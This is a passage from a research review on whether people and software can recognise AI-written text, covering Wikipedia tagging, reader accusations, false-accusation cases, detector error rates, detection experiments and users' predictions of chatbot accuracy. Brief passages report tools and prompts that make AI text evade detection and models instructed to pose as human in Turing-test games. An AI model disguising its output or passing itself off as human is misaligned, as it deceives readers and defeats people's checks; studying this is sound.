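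### From naming features to citing a shared list

Over ten months, the reasons Wikipedia editors gave became shorter and less specific. In December 2025, roughly 80% of reasons named a feature of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and more than 80% cited an outside authority. At first that authority was almost always "Signs of AI writing", an essay that editors maintain together. From July, most of these reasons linked instead to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the cleanup of AI text, usually with no other explanation.

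A bare link can still point to good evidence. If someone on the noticeboard has already found invented references in a contributor's work, an editor who tags the contributor's other articles has good reason to link to that discussion. But readers can't tell from the link alone whether anyone examined the article itself.

Three of the 797 editors who used the tag placed about 70% of the tags, so the totals mostly reflect the habits of those three. With them excluded, the shift toward bare links still happened, but it was later and smaller. The three had started the practice, and others took it up about two months later.

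The essay also influences what editors notice. Editors add signs to it from their own experience, and other editors then cite those signs. The researchers tested whether this narrowed the vocabulary of editors' reasons by using Heaps' law, under which the number of distinct words *V* in a text of *N* words grows roughly as *V* = *KN*ᵝ, where *K* and *β* are constants fitted to the text. A lower *β* means that new words appear more slowly. It was 0.44 for reasons that cited the essay and 0.60 for those that did not, so doubling the amount of text would add about 36% more distinct words in the first group and 52% in the second. Editors who like set phrases may also be more likely to cite the essay, so the essay may not be the only cause.

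People also use the list to hide AI writing. Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents, is based on the essay and removes the listed signs from a text. As more people use such tools, AI text will show fewer of the signs, but people who have always liked dashes will keep using them.

### Readers who accuse books

Book buyers usually aren't looking for AI text, as Wikipedia editors who use the tag often are, so their accusations show what makes ordinary readers suspicious without prompting. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 books from eight Amazon bestseller lists in late February and early March 2026. The reviews came from the first pages of each book's critical reviews, which Amazon ranks by helpfulness, and an extra page of its one-star reviews.

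The AI model GPT-5.2 then scored how prominently each review accused the book of being AI-generated. It was told to ignore remarks about AI as a subject. A human check of 50 reviews matched the model's classification in 49 cases. The model marked 38 reviews (4.4%) as accusations, but two of these were not about AI writing. One of the two was from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and its writer probably meant that a human ghostwriter had written the book.

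Accusations were much more common for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews (35.1%) made one. In no other category did the share reach 6%, and in American history it was 0.8%. All 13 concerned just three books. The reviewers gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for the accusation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
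| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images or ChatGPT-style formatting | 4 |
| An author who seemed not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

Half of the accusations either had no evidence or relied mainly on the complaint that a book was thin or badly written, which has always been true of some books by human authors. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing.

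Readers were also more likely to blame AI when the book was about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those about AI or machine learning books also accused the book of being AI-generated, compared with 4.4% of those about gardening, history and self-help books. The subject may put the idea in readers' heads, or books about AI may contain more AI text. Self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers, which fits the second explanation, but Dibia could not separate the two.

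Like some of the Vermont students, some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI. In an earlier study that Dibia cites, people who often use chatbots for writing instead treated flawless grammar as a sign. Flawless grammar is the better cue for current systems, which rarely make surface errors, but it is weak evidence because careful writers and copy editors also produce it.

The 4.4% applies only to prominent criticism of bestsellers. Dibia chose critical reviews on purpose, so the share of all readers who suspected AI was probably much lower.

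### How users picture the chatbot

Whether people suspect a text because it has mistakes or because it has none depends on whether they expect AI to be clumsy or precise. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied what people expect in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. They watched 20 students at King's College London use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend trip, explaining their thinking as they worked.

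Participants most often pictured a search engine that looks up a question and summarizes the results. That version of Copilot worked much like this, basing its replies on a Bing search. This suggests that some people who told pollsters that a chatbot looks up answers in a database had web search in mind.

The participants' other conclusions were less accurate. Most thought Copilot chose its information by popularity, though they disagreed about whether this meant clicks, search rankings or the number of sites with the same information. They commonly expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources had not changed, although chatbots choose their words partly at random. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own question.

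They also knew that chatbots can hallucinate but worried less about this when an answer came with links, which they mostly did not open. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, judged a source reliable because of its web address and its apparent connection to the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the participant found that it described "SAGE & THYME", a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant had believed the answer because it sounded logical, and began to doubt it only after opening the link.

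Participants generally didn't think of the systems that choose videos on TikTok as AI. They called those "the algorithm" and used "AI" for things that hold a conversation. This matches the Pew survey, in which few people thought of search engines when asked about AI.

How people interpret a strange reply also depends on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a background in computing or long experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the system was acting on its own, which they found uncanny and frightening. Trust may also depend on how people think these systems work. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), a study of 21 people, found four views of where a user's data goes, and people's trust in the products was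 related to which view they held.

Interviews like these show which theories people hold but not how common each one is. Seymour and colleagues recruited only students, and all but three were women. Asking why Copilot chose a particular website may also have led some participants to make up a theory on the spot.

### Accusations that failed

Schools, universities and literary prizes can punish people whose writing looks AI-generated. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism. Turnitin, a program that many universities use to check student work, had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, though he told the professor that he had used the writing assistant Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Turnitin's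 score is the share of a text that the program attributes to AI, not a probability, but the three programs can't all have been right.

The university upheld the accusation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, reported that his essay had been deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. This fits the Vermont researchers' account, since someone judged the essay against what they expected of its author.

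In January 2026 a court annulled the finding. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, ruled that it lacked a valid basis, because the professor had since suggested in an email that Newby tell the university he did not write the essay with AI. The judge also found that the university had ignored the other detectors' results and had let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The judge did not investigate who wrote the essay or rule on whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not.

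A case in England ended more clearly. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, described it in *AI and academic misconduct*, published in July 2025. Another student with autism received a zero after a panel compared an essay with the student's other work and decided that it contained large sections of AI text. The university had already accepted that the student had not used AI in an earlier essay that detection software had flagged. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's plans and notes or shared all its evidence. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

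*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another student, a non-native English speaker, who told a misconduct hearing about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI, and the OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. The OIA has told universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against non-native speakers and disabled students, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

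In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic then reported that Pangram, a widely used AI detector, had marked his whole story as AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. Critics also pointed out that the story differed from his earlier work. Kundizeza denied using AI and replied that writers can change their style and improve over five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). The prize's organizers interviewed him, examined the metadata of his drafts and let the award stand (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). They did not say in detail what the drafts showed.

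Earlier in the year, Jamir Nazir won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize after a similar accusation. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported that the organizers were satisfied that he had not used AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported that all the writers accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. But the Caine Prize is for African writers, so its winners would be mostly nonwhite anyway. A test for bias would need to compare how often people accuse white and nonwhite finalists across many prizes.

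Drafts don't always clear an author. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but they did not remove the suspicion. Friedman points out that writers can use AI throughout revision, so drafts prove less than authors hope. It is not known whether the novelist used AI. She and Kundizeza had similar evidence but fared very differently, because there is no agreed standard of proof.

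### How often detection software is wrong

Detectors can mark human writing as AI-generated and miss AI text, and how often they make each error depends heavily on the text. The most widely quoted figure for the first error comes from a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly marked 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, November 2026) cites this figure as evidence that detectors fail, without mentioning its date. Goldbach, who built plagiarism software for a decade, may be right that universities should not rely on detectors, but a 2023 test is weak evidence about the programs they use now.

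Another 2023 test, by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, had a better result for ordinary human writing. Morgenstern and colleagues report that its 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of human-written texts, but only 76% of those that a machine had translated into English. A student who writes an essay in another language and machine-translates it could therefore have faced a much higher risk of a false accusation. That student used AI in a sense, but only to translate the essay.

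Newer detectors can still miss AI text that people have made harder to recognize. Dibia cites a 2025 study in which leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose that a model wrote from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% of prose from a model fine-tuned on a particular author's work. A low detector score doesn't prove that a human wrote a text. Even a low false alarm rate can lead to many false accusations when a university checks thousands of honest essays.

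### Why these records can't show who was right

None of this research measured how often people's suspicions were correct. Morgenstern and colleagues chose not to ask whether the Wikipedia tags were right. Dibia could be certain only about the two books that predate ChatGPT. Running a detector on the texts would not show whether the suspicions were correct, because when a reader and a detector disagree, either could be wrong.

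The accusations that reach courts, ombudsmen and newspapers are also unrepresentative. Newby's family could afford a lawyer. Students who used AI and admitted it have little reason to appeal, and innocent students who accepted a penalty leave no public record. The public cases prove that false accusations happen and can do serious harm, but nobody can calculate from them what share of accusations are false.

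The records also leave out the texts that nobody questioned. An article without a tag may be a human's work or AI writing that every editor missed. To find out how often people are right, researchers need to show them texts whose origin is known.

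## Experiments on whether people can recognise AI writing

In a typical detection experiment, researchers collect texts by people, have a language model write others of the same kind, and show readers a mixture without saying which is which. Readers label each text as human or AI, and in many experiments they also report how sure they are.

Detection accuracy is the share of texts that readers sort correctly. It depends on the hit rate, which is the share of AI texts that a reader flags as AI, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of human texts that the reader flags as AI. When half the texts are human, someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

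In some experiments, participants read one text at a time, as a teacher would read an essay, and decide whether AI wrote it. In others, they see a human text and an AI text side by side and choose which one AI wrote. Pairs are usually easier, because participants can compare the two texts and know that exactly one came from AI.

### Tests of older models

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022; journal version 2023) is the best-known evidence that people can't recognize AI writing. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged 7,600 short self-descriptions of the kind people write for Airbnb, dating sites or freelance marketplaces. Some came from real users, and the rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on profiles from the same sites.

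In the three main experiments, participants identified the source only 50% to 52% of the time. Offering some of them a bonus for good answers made no difference, and neither did telling others after each answer whether they were right. The profiles were only 30 to 90 words long, and the median participant spent about 14 seconds on each.

Participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas. To find out whether the texts contained any usable signs, Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people whether the profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. One rule labelled a profile AI-generated if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. Nonsense and repetition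 were weak signs, but participants would have done better by relying on them alone.

The researchers then had the models write many profiles and kept those with features that earlier participants had taken as signs of human writing. New participants judged 65.7% of these profiles to be written by humans, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Readers did even worse with poetry. In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, cited by Dibia, they correctly identified a poem's source only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers who prefer the AI poems but assume that the better poem is human will score below 50%.

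Both results concern models that companies have since replaced. They show that readers could fail to recognise writing even by the AI of 2024 and earlier. Readers' accuracy with later models could be lower, because the models write better, or higher, because readers have had more practice.

### Tests of newer models

Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026 in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* and concluded that people are still mostly guessing whether something was made by AI. In 17 of the studies (2,285 participants), the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six (916 participants), they concluded that people did. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%.

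That count understates how well readers did. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy program were 97% and 99% accurate, but because there were only two of them, the result did not count as clearly above chance. Many of the other studies also had fewer than 25 readers, so a real ability to recognise AI writing could easily have gone unnoticed.

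A larger experiment with news articles did find that readers could barely tell AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers made 2,318 judgments of articles by people and by six language models, ranging from GPT-4o to models small enough to run on a good home computer. They gave human and AI articles nearly identical average scores, and no model was easier to recognize than the others. However, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, so an average close to guessing can hide differences between readers.

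Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5. They used a psychological test in which people read a short story about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character meant. They paired human answers with answers from one of the models, keeping only correct ones so that readers couldn't identify the AI by its reasoning mistakes. Each of 3,824 participants judged one pair, with half asked to pick the AI answer and half the human one.

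The researchers measured performance as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is how often readers chose the first answer when it was right and *F* is how often they chose it when it was wrong. *z* turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A *d′* of 0 means the reader is guessing. For a reader with no preference for either position, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers.

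When Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick the AI answer, their average *d′*, a measure of how well they could tell AI and human answers apart (0 is chance), was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When people had to pick the human answer, it was 1.10 and 0.27. These scores correspond to 75% and 65% correct on the first task and 71% and 55% on the second. The percentages are approximate because the study averaged *d′* over many pairs.

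People can fail at such a test because the texts are alike or because they miss the differences. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to sort the same pairs by 12 features, including length, typing errors and punctuation. It was 98.3% accurate for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's writing was closer to human writing, but people's performance dropped mostly because they didn't use signs that were still there. When asked to judge the pairs, GPT-5 scored above 2 (about 85% correct) on both tasks.

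Current models are even better at recognizing AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave single documents to 72 models without web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written the prose in 94% of 860 sampled documents. On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. The models did worse when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the wording, and even Fable 5.2 recognized only 81% of those texts. Text from 2026 therefore still contains reliable signs of its origin. The human readers in these experiments did not see text from models as recent as Fable 5.2, so it is unknown how well people would recognize it.

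In everyday life, people also aren't usually looking for AI. Detection experiments warn participants that some of the texts are AI-generated, which probably makes them more vigilant. In a very small study that Ramos reviews, 21 women chatted with a person and with a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had received no warning.

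### Passing as human in conversation

People can ask questions in a conversation, which gives them more to work with than a finished text. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested whether people could recognise AI in conversation, using a version of the imitation game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, including those in a repeat of the experiment with 15-minute conversations.

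Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate for the real people it competed with. Both models were told to play a specific human character with a particular way of writing. Without those instructions, judges chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time and LLaMa 38% of the time.

When GPT-4.5 played a character, judges were right only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People can't score that far below chance unless they notice real differences and draw the wrong conclusion. According to Bergen, the models succeeded by making human-like mistakes rather than by showing knowledge. A judge who expects a machine to be knowledgeable and formal will mistake a casual, fallible one for the human. Without the character, GPT-4.5 behaved more as people expect AI to, and judges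 were right 64% of the time.

The result is often summed up as AI passing the Turing test, but it depends on what the user asks the model to do. A normal ChatGPT reply is easier to recognise than the model the judges faced, which was told to pose as a human, but a scammer's chatbot may be just as hard to recognise. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Judges chose it as the human 23% of the time, so some of them must have been guessing or using very poor cues.

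### Readers who can tell

A small group of readers has recognised AI writing almost perfectly, so it is false that nobody can. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge whether AI had written nonfiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. For each article, the readers rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

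The researchers used 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half were written by people and came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a model wrote an article from the same title, subtitle, target length and publication name, so readers couldn't identify the AI articles by their topic. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps. In one batch, the researchers had the AI articles paraphrased. For the last batch, they compiled the clues their best readers used into a guide and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it.

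Five people judged the first batch of articles. Four of them never used chatbots or used them only for purposes other than writing, and they did little better than chance, flagging 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who all did about as well. Together, the five experienced readers flagged 93% of the AI articles in the first batch and about 3% of the human ones.

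Only these five readers judged the remaining batches. Russell and colleagues found that the five's majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which included the batch written to avoid detection. The readers had received no training and did not learn which of their answers were wrong.

The researchers chose the last four readers for their experience, not their scores, so luck is unlikely to explain the results. But the group had only five people, and they used chatbots for work such as editing, copywriting and creative writing. Some of their skill may come from years of working with text rather than from using chatbots, and the experiment can't separate the two.

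The majority vote also hides some poor individual results. One of the five readers flagged only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the AI articles in the final batch, because they took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch, and a third 23% of those in the final batch. A teacher who judges an essay alone has no majority vote to correct such errors.

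Experienced readers have also done well in other languages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers who studied or worked on language models judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% and ranged from 100% on some Italian, Russian and Arabic news to about 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and on Arabic tweets in dialect.

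Most of these tests used pairs of texts, so the average is weak evidence of how well the same people would judge a single text. In the two tests that used single texts, they scored 50.1% on the Arabic tweets and 80.0% on Russian academic summaries. Wang and colleagues excluded people with little experience of AI because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. Several tests had only one judge.

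Asking readers which of two texts a human wrote can also mislead researchers about what readers are detecting. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 people pairs of opinion pieces and asked them this question. All the writers had used the same chatbot, and most had pasted its text almost unchanged. Half the writers had been warned that detection software would check their work, and judges chose the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. The test made judges choose a piece even when the correct answer would have been "neither". Tabach calls the 54% statistically significant, but the calculation treats 1,999 judgments of only 41 documents as independent, so the preference could reflect a few documents that happened to sound more natural.

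Experience with chatbots also made some difference for ordinary readers. In the GPT-5 test by Zhao and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often were better at picking the AI answer, though not at picking the human one. Jakesch and colleagues ran their earlier experiments when few people had used a chatbot for writing, and found no group that did much better than chance, even among people who said they had technical knowledge.

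### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can recognise AI writing. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the four inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, though their answers were about as accurate as guesses. The five experienced readers averaged 4.39 and got almost everything right. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reports that earlier studies found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy with faces, videos, artworks and poems.

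The experienced readers were better calibrated. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 when they first read text from o1-pro, and in the batch designed to fool them they gave 15% of their judgments the lowest possible confidence rating. Inexperienced readers judged only the first batch, so nobody knows whether their confidence would have fallen too. The survey finding that most Americans feel at least somewhat able to spot an AI video is therefore almost no evidence of whether they can.

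### What readers look for and what differs

AI text usually has fewer surface errors than human text, but readers who expect AI to write badly look for mistakes as a sign of AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues measured how each feature of a profile changed the odds that readers would call it AI-generated and the odds that it was.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI | Odds that it was AI |
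|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 11% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Rare word pairs | 4% higher | 33% lower |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | 5% lower | 13% higher |
| Words about family | 9% lower | No reliable difference |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, though they gave repetition much too little weight. They misjudged what grammar, long words, rare word pairs and contractions indicated, and they took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although the models wrote about family just as often. Readers cited errors as a sign of AI in 7% of the explanations they gave for their judgments, and as a sign of a human writer in 5%. The Vermont students disagreed about errors in the same way.

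Later experiments show that knowing AI writes grammatically helps people recognise its texts. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who agreed that AI produces grammatically correct texts judged authorship better than those who disagreed, at least among participants who received no feedback. The AI texts in that experiment were largely correct. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers believed that people write more grammatically than AI, while experienced readers did not.

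Typing errors are now some evidence that a person wrote a text, but many readers give them too little weight. GPT-5's answers differed from people's mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and no longer in length. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that participants still gave considerable weight to length, which had been a good sign of GPT-4. When asked to find the AI answer, people who often used chatbots no longer relied on length and used punctuation and typing errors instead.

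A typing error is weak evidence that a person wrote something, because anyone can tell a model to make mistakes. The models that passed as human in Jones and Bergen's conversations did so partly by making humanlike errors.

The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary, such as the words "testament" and "crucial", in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three items, in 36%. Other explanations mentioned unoriginal ideas, or quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One reader noticed the names in the articles. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of those by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude. In the multilingual study, human texts had more concrete details, such as figures, places and names of institutions, and varied more in length and style.

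Useful cues sometimes misled even the experienced readers. When they mistook a human-written article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the article contained a word that chatbots also use often. Inexperienced readers made this mistake more crudely, treating any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Even the best readers rarely seemed to rely on factual accuracy to judge authorship, so Russell and colleagues did not investigate it. People who believe that AI is error-prone may thus be right that it makes factual errors but wrong that it makes grammatical ones, and then judge authorship by the grammar.

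The reasons people give also don't fully reflect what influenced them. In the GPT-4 test, the features participants mentioned were a moderately good match for those that predicted their choices. When participants looked for GPT-5's answers, the overlap was no greater than chance. A Wikipedia editor or a student who cites dashes as a sign of AI writing may therefore have reacted to something else.

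### Images and voices

People recognize AI voices more often than AI text, and images fall in between, according to Ramos's review. All three voice studies in the review found listeners above chance, and in one of them 36 Korean adults were right 75.4% of the time. But the researchers in another concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify cloned voices. Results for images depend heavily on the generator. In one study, 104 adults recognized 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those made by a generator called FLUX.1-dev. In a study of AI-generated faces, 166 adults did worse than chance, while another study with 250 adults found that some people were consistently better than others. However, the review doesn't establish which medium is hardest, because the studies used different people, generators and tests.

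### How many accusations are right

Most detection experiments use about as many AI texts as human ones, but AI may have written a much smaller share of the essays a teacher receives. This share, called the base rate, strongly affects how often an accusation of AI use is correct.

Suppose a teacher has 100 essays and AI wrote 20 of them. The teacher flags 60% of the AI essays and 30% of the human ones. That makes 12 correct flags and 24 wrong ones, so two in three accusations are false. The teacher has sorted 68 of the 100 essays correctly, but would have sorted 80 correctly by flagging none.

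If *b* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of accusations that are correct is *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*). The table shows the share of accusations that are false for three kinds of reader. The second row uses a study in Ramos in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. The third uses the five experienced readers' individual results on their first batch.

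| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False accusations if half the texts are AI | If 20% are AI | If 5% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher in the example | 60% | 30% | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 39% | 72% | 92% |
| Experienced readers | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3% | 12% | 40% |

The lecturers did better than chance in the experiment, but in a class where AI wrote one essay in five, nearly three-quarters of their accusations would be false. If AI wrote only one essay in 20, even the experienced readers would be wrong in two accusations out of five. They might do worse with student essays, because Russell and colleagues tested them on professional journalism.

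Requiring several experienced readers to agree would help prevent false accusations. When five such readers decided by majority vote, they did not wrongly label any of 150 human-written articles as AI. Their actual false alarm rate could still be about 2%, however. In a class where AI wrote one essay in 20, that rate would make more than a quarter of the panel's accusations false.

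## Experiments on whether people can predict where AI will succeed

People deciding whether to give a chatbot a task have to predict whether it will answer correctly, usually after seeing only a few of its earlier answers. Researchers can test these predictions more directly than survey opinions, because they can give the model the same task and compare the result with the prediction.

### What people infer from one answer

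People often judge each other's abilities from small samples. For example, if a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, you might also expect them to be good at constructing sentences (MIT, *Large language models don't behave like people*). Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether people reason about AI the same way, and whether this leads them to the right conclusions, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

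Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the same model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

Let *x* be the question the participant makes a prediction about, *x′* the question whose answer the participant sees, and *f* the model. The first estimate, *b*(*x* | *f*), is the participant's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer *x* correctly. The revised estimate, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is that belief after the participant sees the model's answer to *x′*. Vafa and colleagues call *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) the human generalization function. The change in belief is the revised estimate minus the first. If someone starts at 0.6 for a question about metabolism and drops to 0.4 after seeing the model get a chemistry question wrong, the change is −0.2.

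The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, including school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers did not change people's estimates. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom reveals little about arithmetic. To collect more changed estimates, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would produce them, and mostly showed participants those pairs. Estimates therefore changed more often in the full data than they would have with random pairs.

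BERT could predict these changes fairly well, so people were generalizing in consistent ways. Its predictions suggest that wrong answers influence people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, it predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about color was unlikely to change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

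Some participants explained their reasoning. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another thought it had "a database of regular and already answered questions" and used this to predict what it would get right. In the Searchlight poll, 45% of Americans chose the same belief.

In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants predicted other people's performance better than that of language models. When they were confident that a person would answer correctly, they were right more often than when they were equally confident about a model. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that people judge AI by rules that work better for humans.

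### Why a better model can serve its user worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example to show why these predictions matter. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. Model B can do everything A can, and it also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose each model has a user with ten questions of each kind. A's user correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic. B's user sees B handle advanced calculus and assumes it can do all mathematics, as a person with that skill could.

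| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Multivariable calculus | Not asked | 10 of 10 |
| Single-variable calculus | Not asked | 0 of 10 |
| Right answers | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 |
| Score if a mistake costs half a point | 10 | 15 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 10 | 10 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | 10 | −10 |

If a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses *c* points, A's user scores 10 and B's user scores 20 − 10*c*. B's user therefore does worse than A's whenever *c* is greater than 1. A user who knew about B's weakness would ask it only the other 20 questions and score 20, so the loss comes entirely from the user's false expectation.

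In general, the accuracy in use of a model *f* is the sum of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all questions *x*. Here *h* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy in use is 100% for A and 67% for B. An ordinary test gives both models the same questions, so B could never score lower than A on it.

The harm from a mistake also determines how sure a user should be before relying on a model. If a right answer gains the user 1 and a wrong one loses them *c*, a user who believes an answer has a chance *b* of being right expects to gain *b* − *c*(1 − *b*), which is positive only if *b* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much.

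Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer from each model, and scored how well those beliefs matched the model's actual performance. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on a threshold, which is set higher when mistakes matter more. A higher threshold means a heavier penalty for confidence in wrong answers. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. A likely reason is that GPT-4 answered more of the first questions correctly, which made people more confident about later questions that it got wrong.

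At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models differed by only 0.013 across 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the gap could be due to chance. GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold was larger. The study also used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and no participant chose which questions to give a model. All eight models are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones.

Real cases like model B did occur. Meta's Llama-2 tracked soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also solved an economics problem and then got basic arithmetic wrong. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the next question right.

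### Mistakes on easy questions

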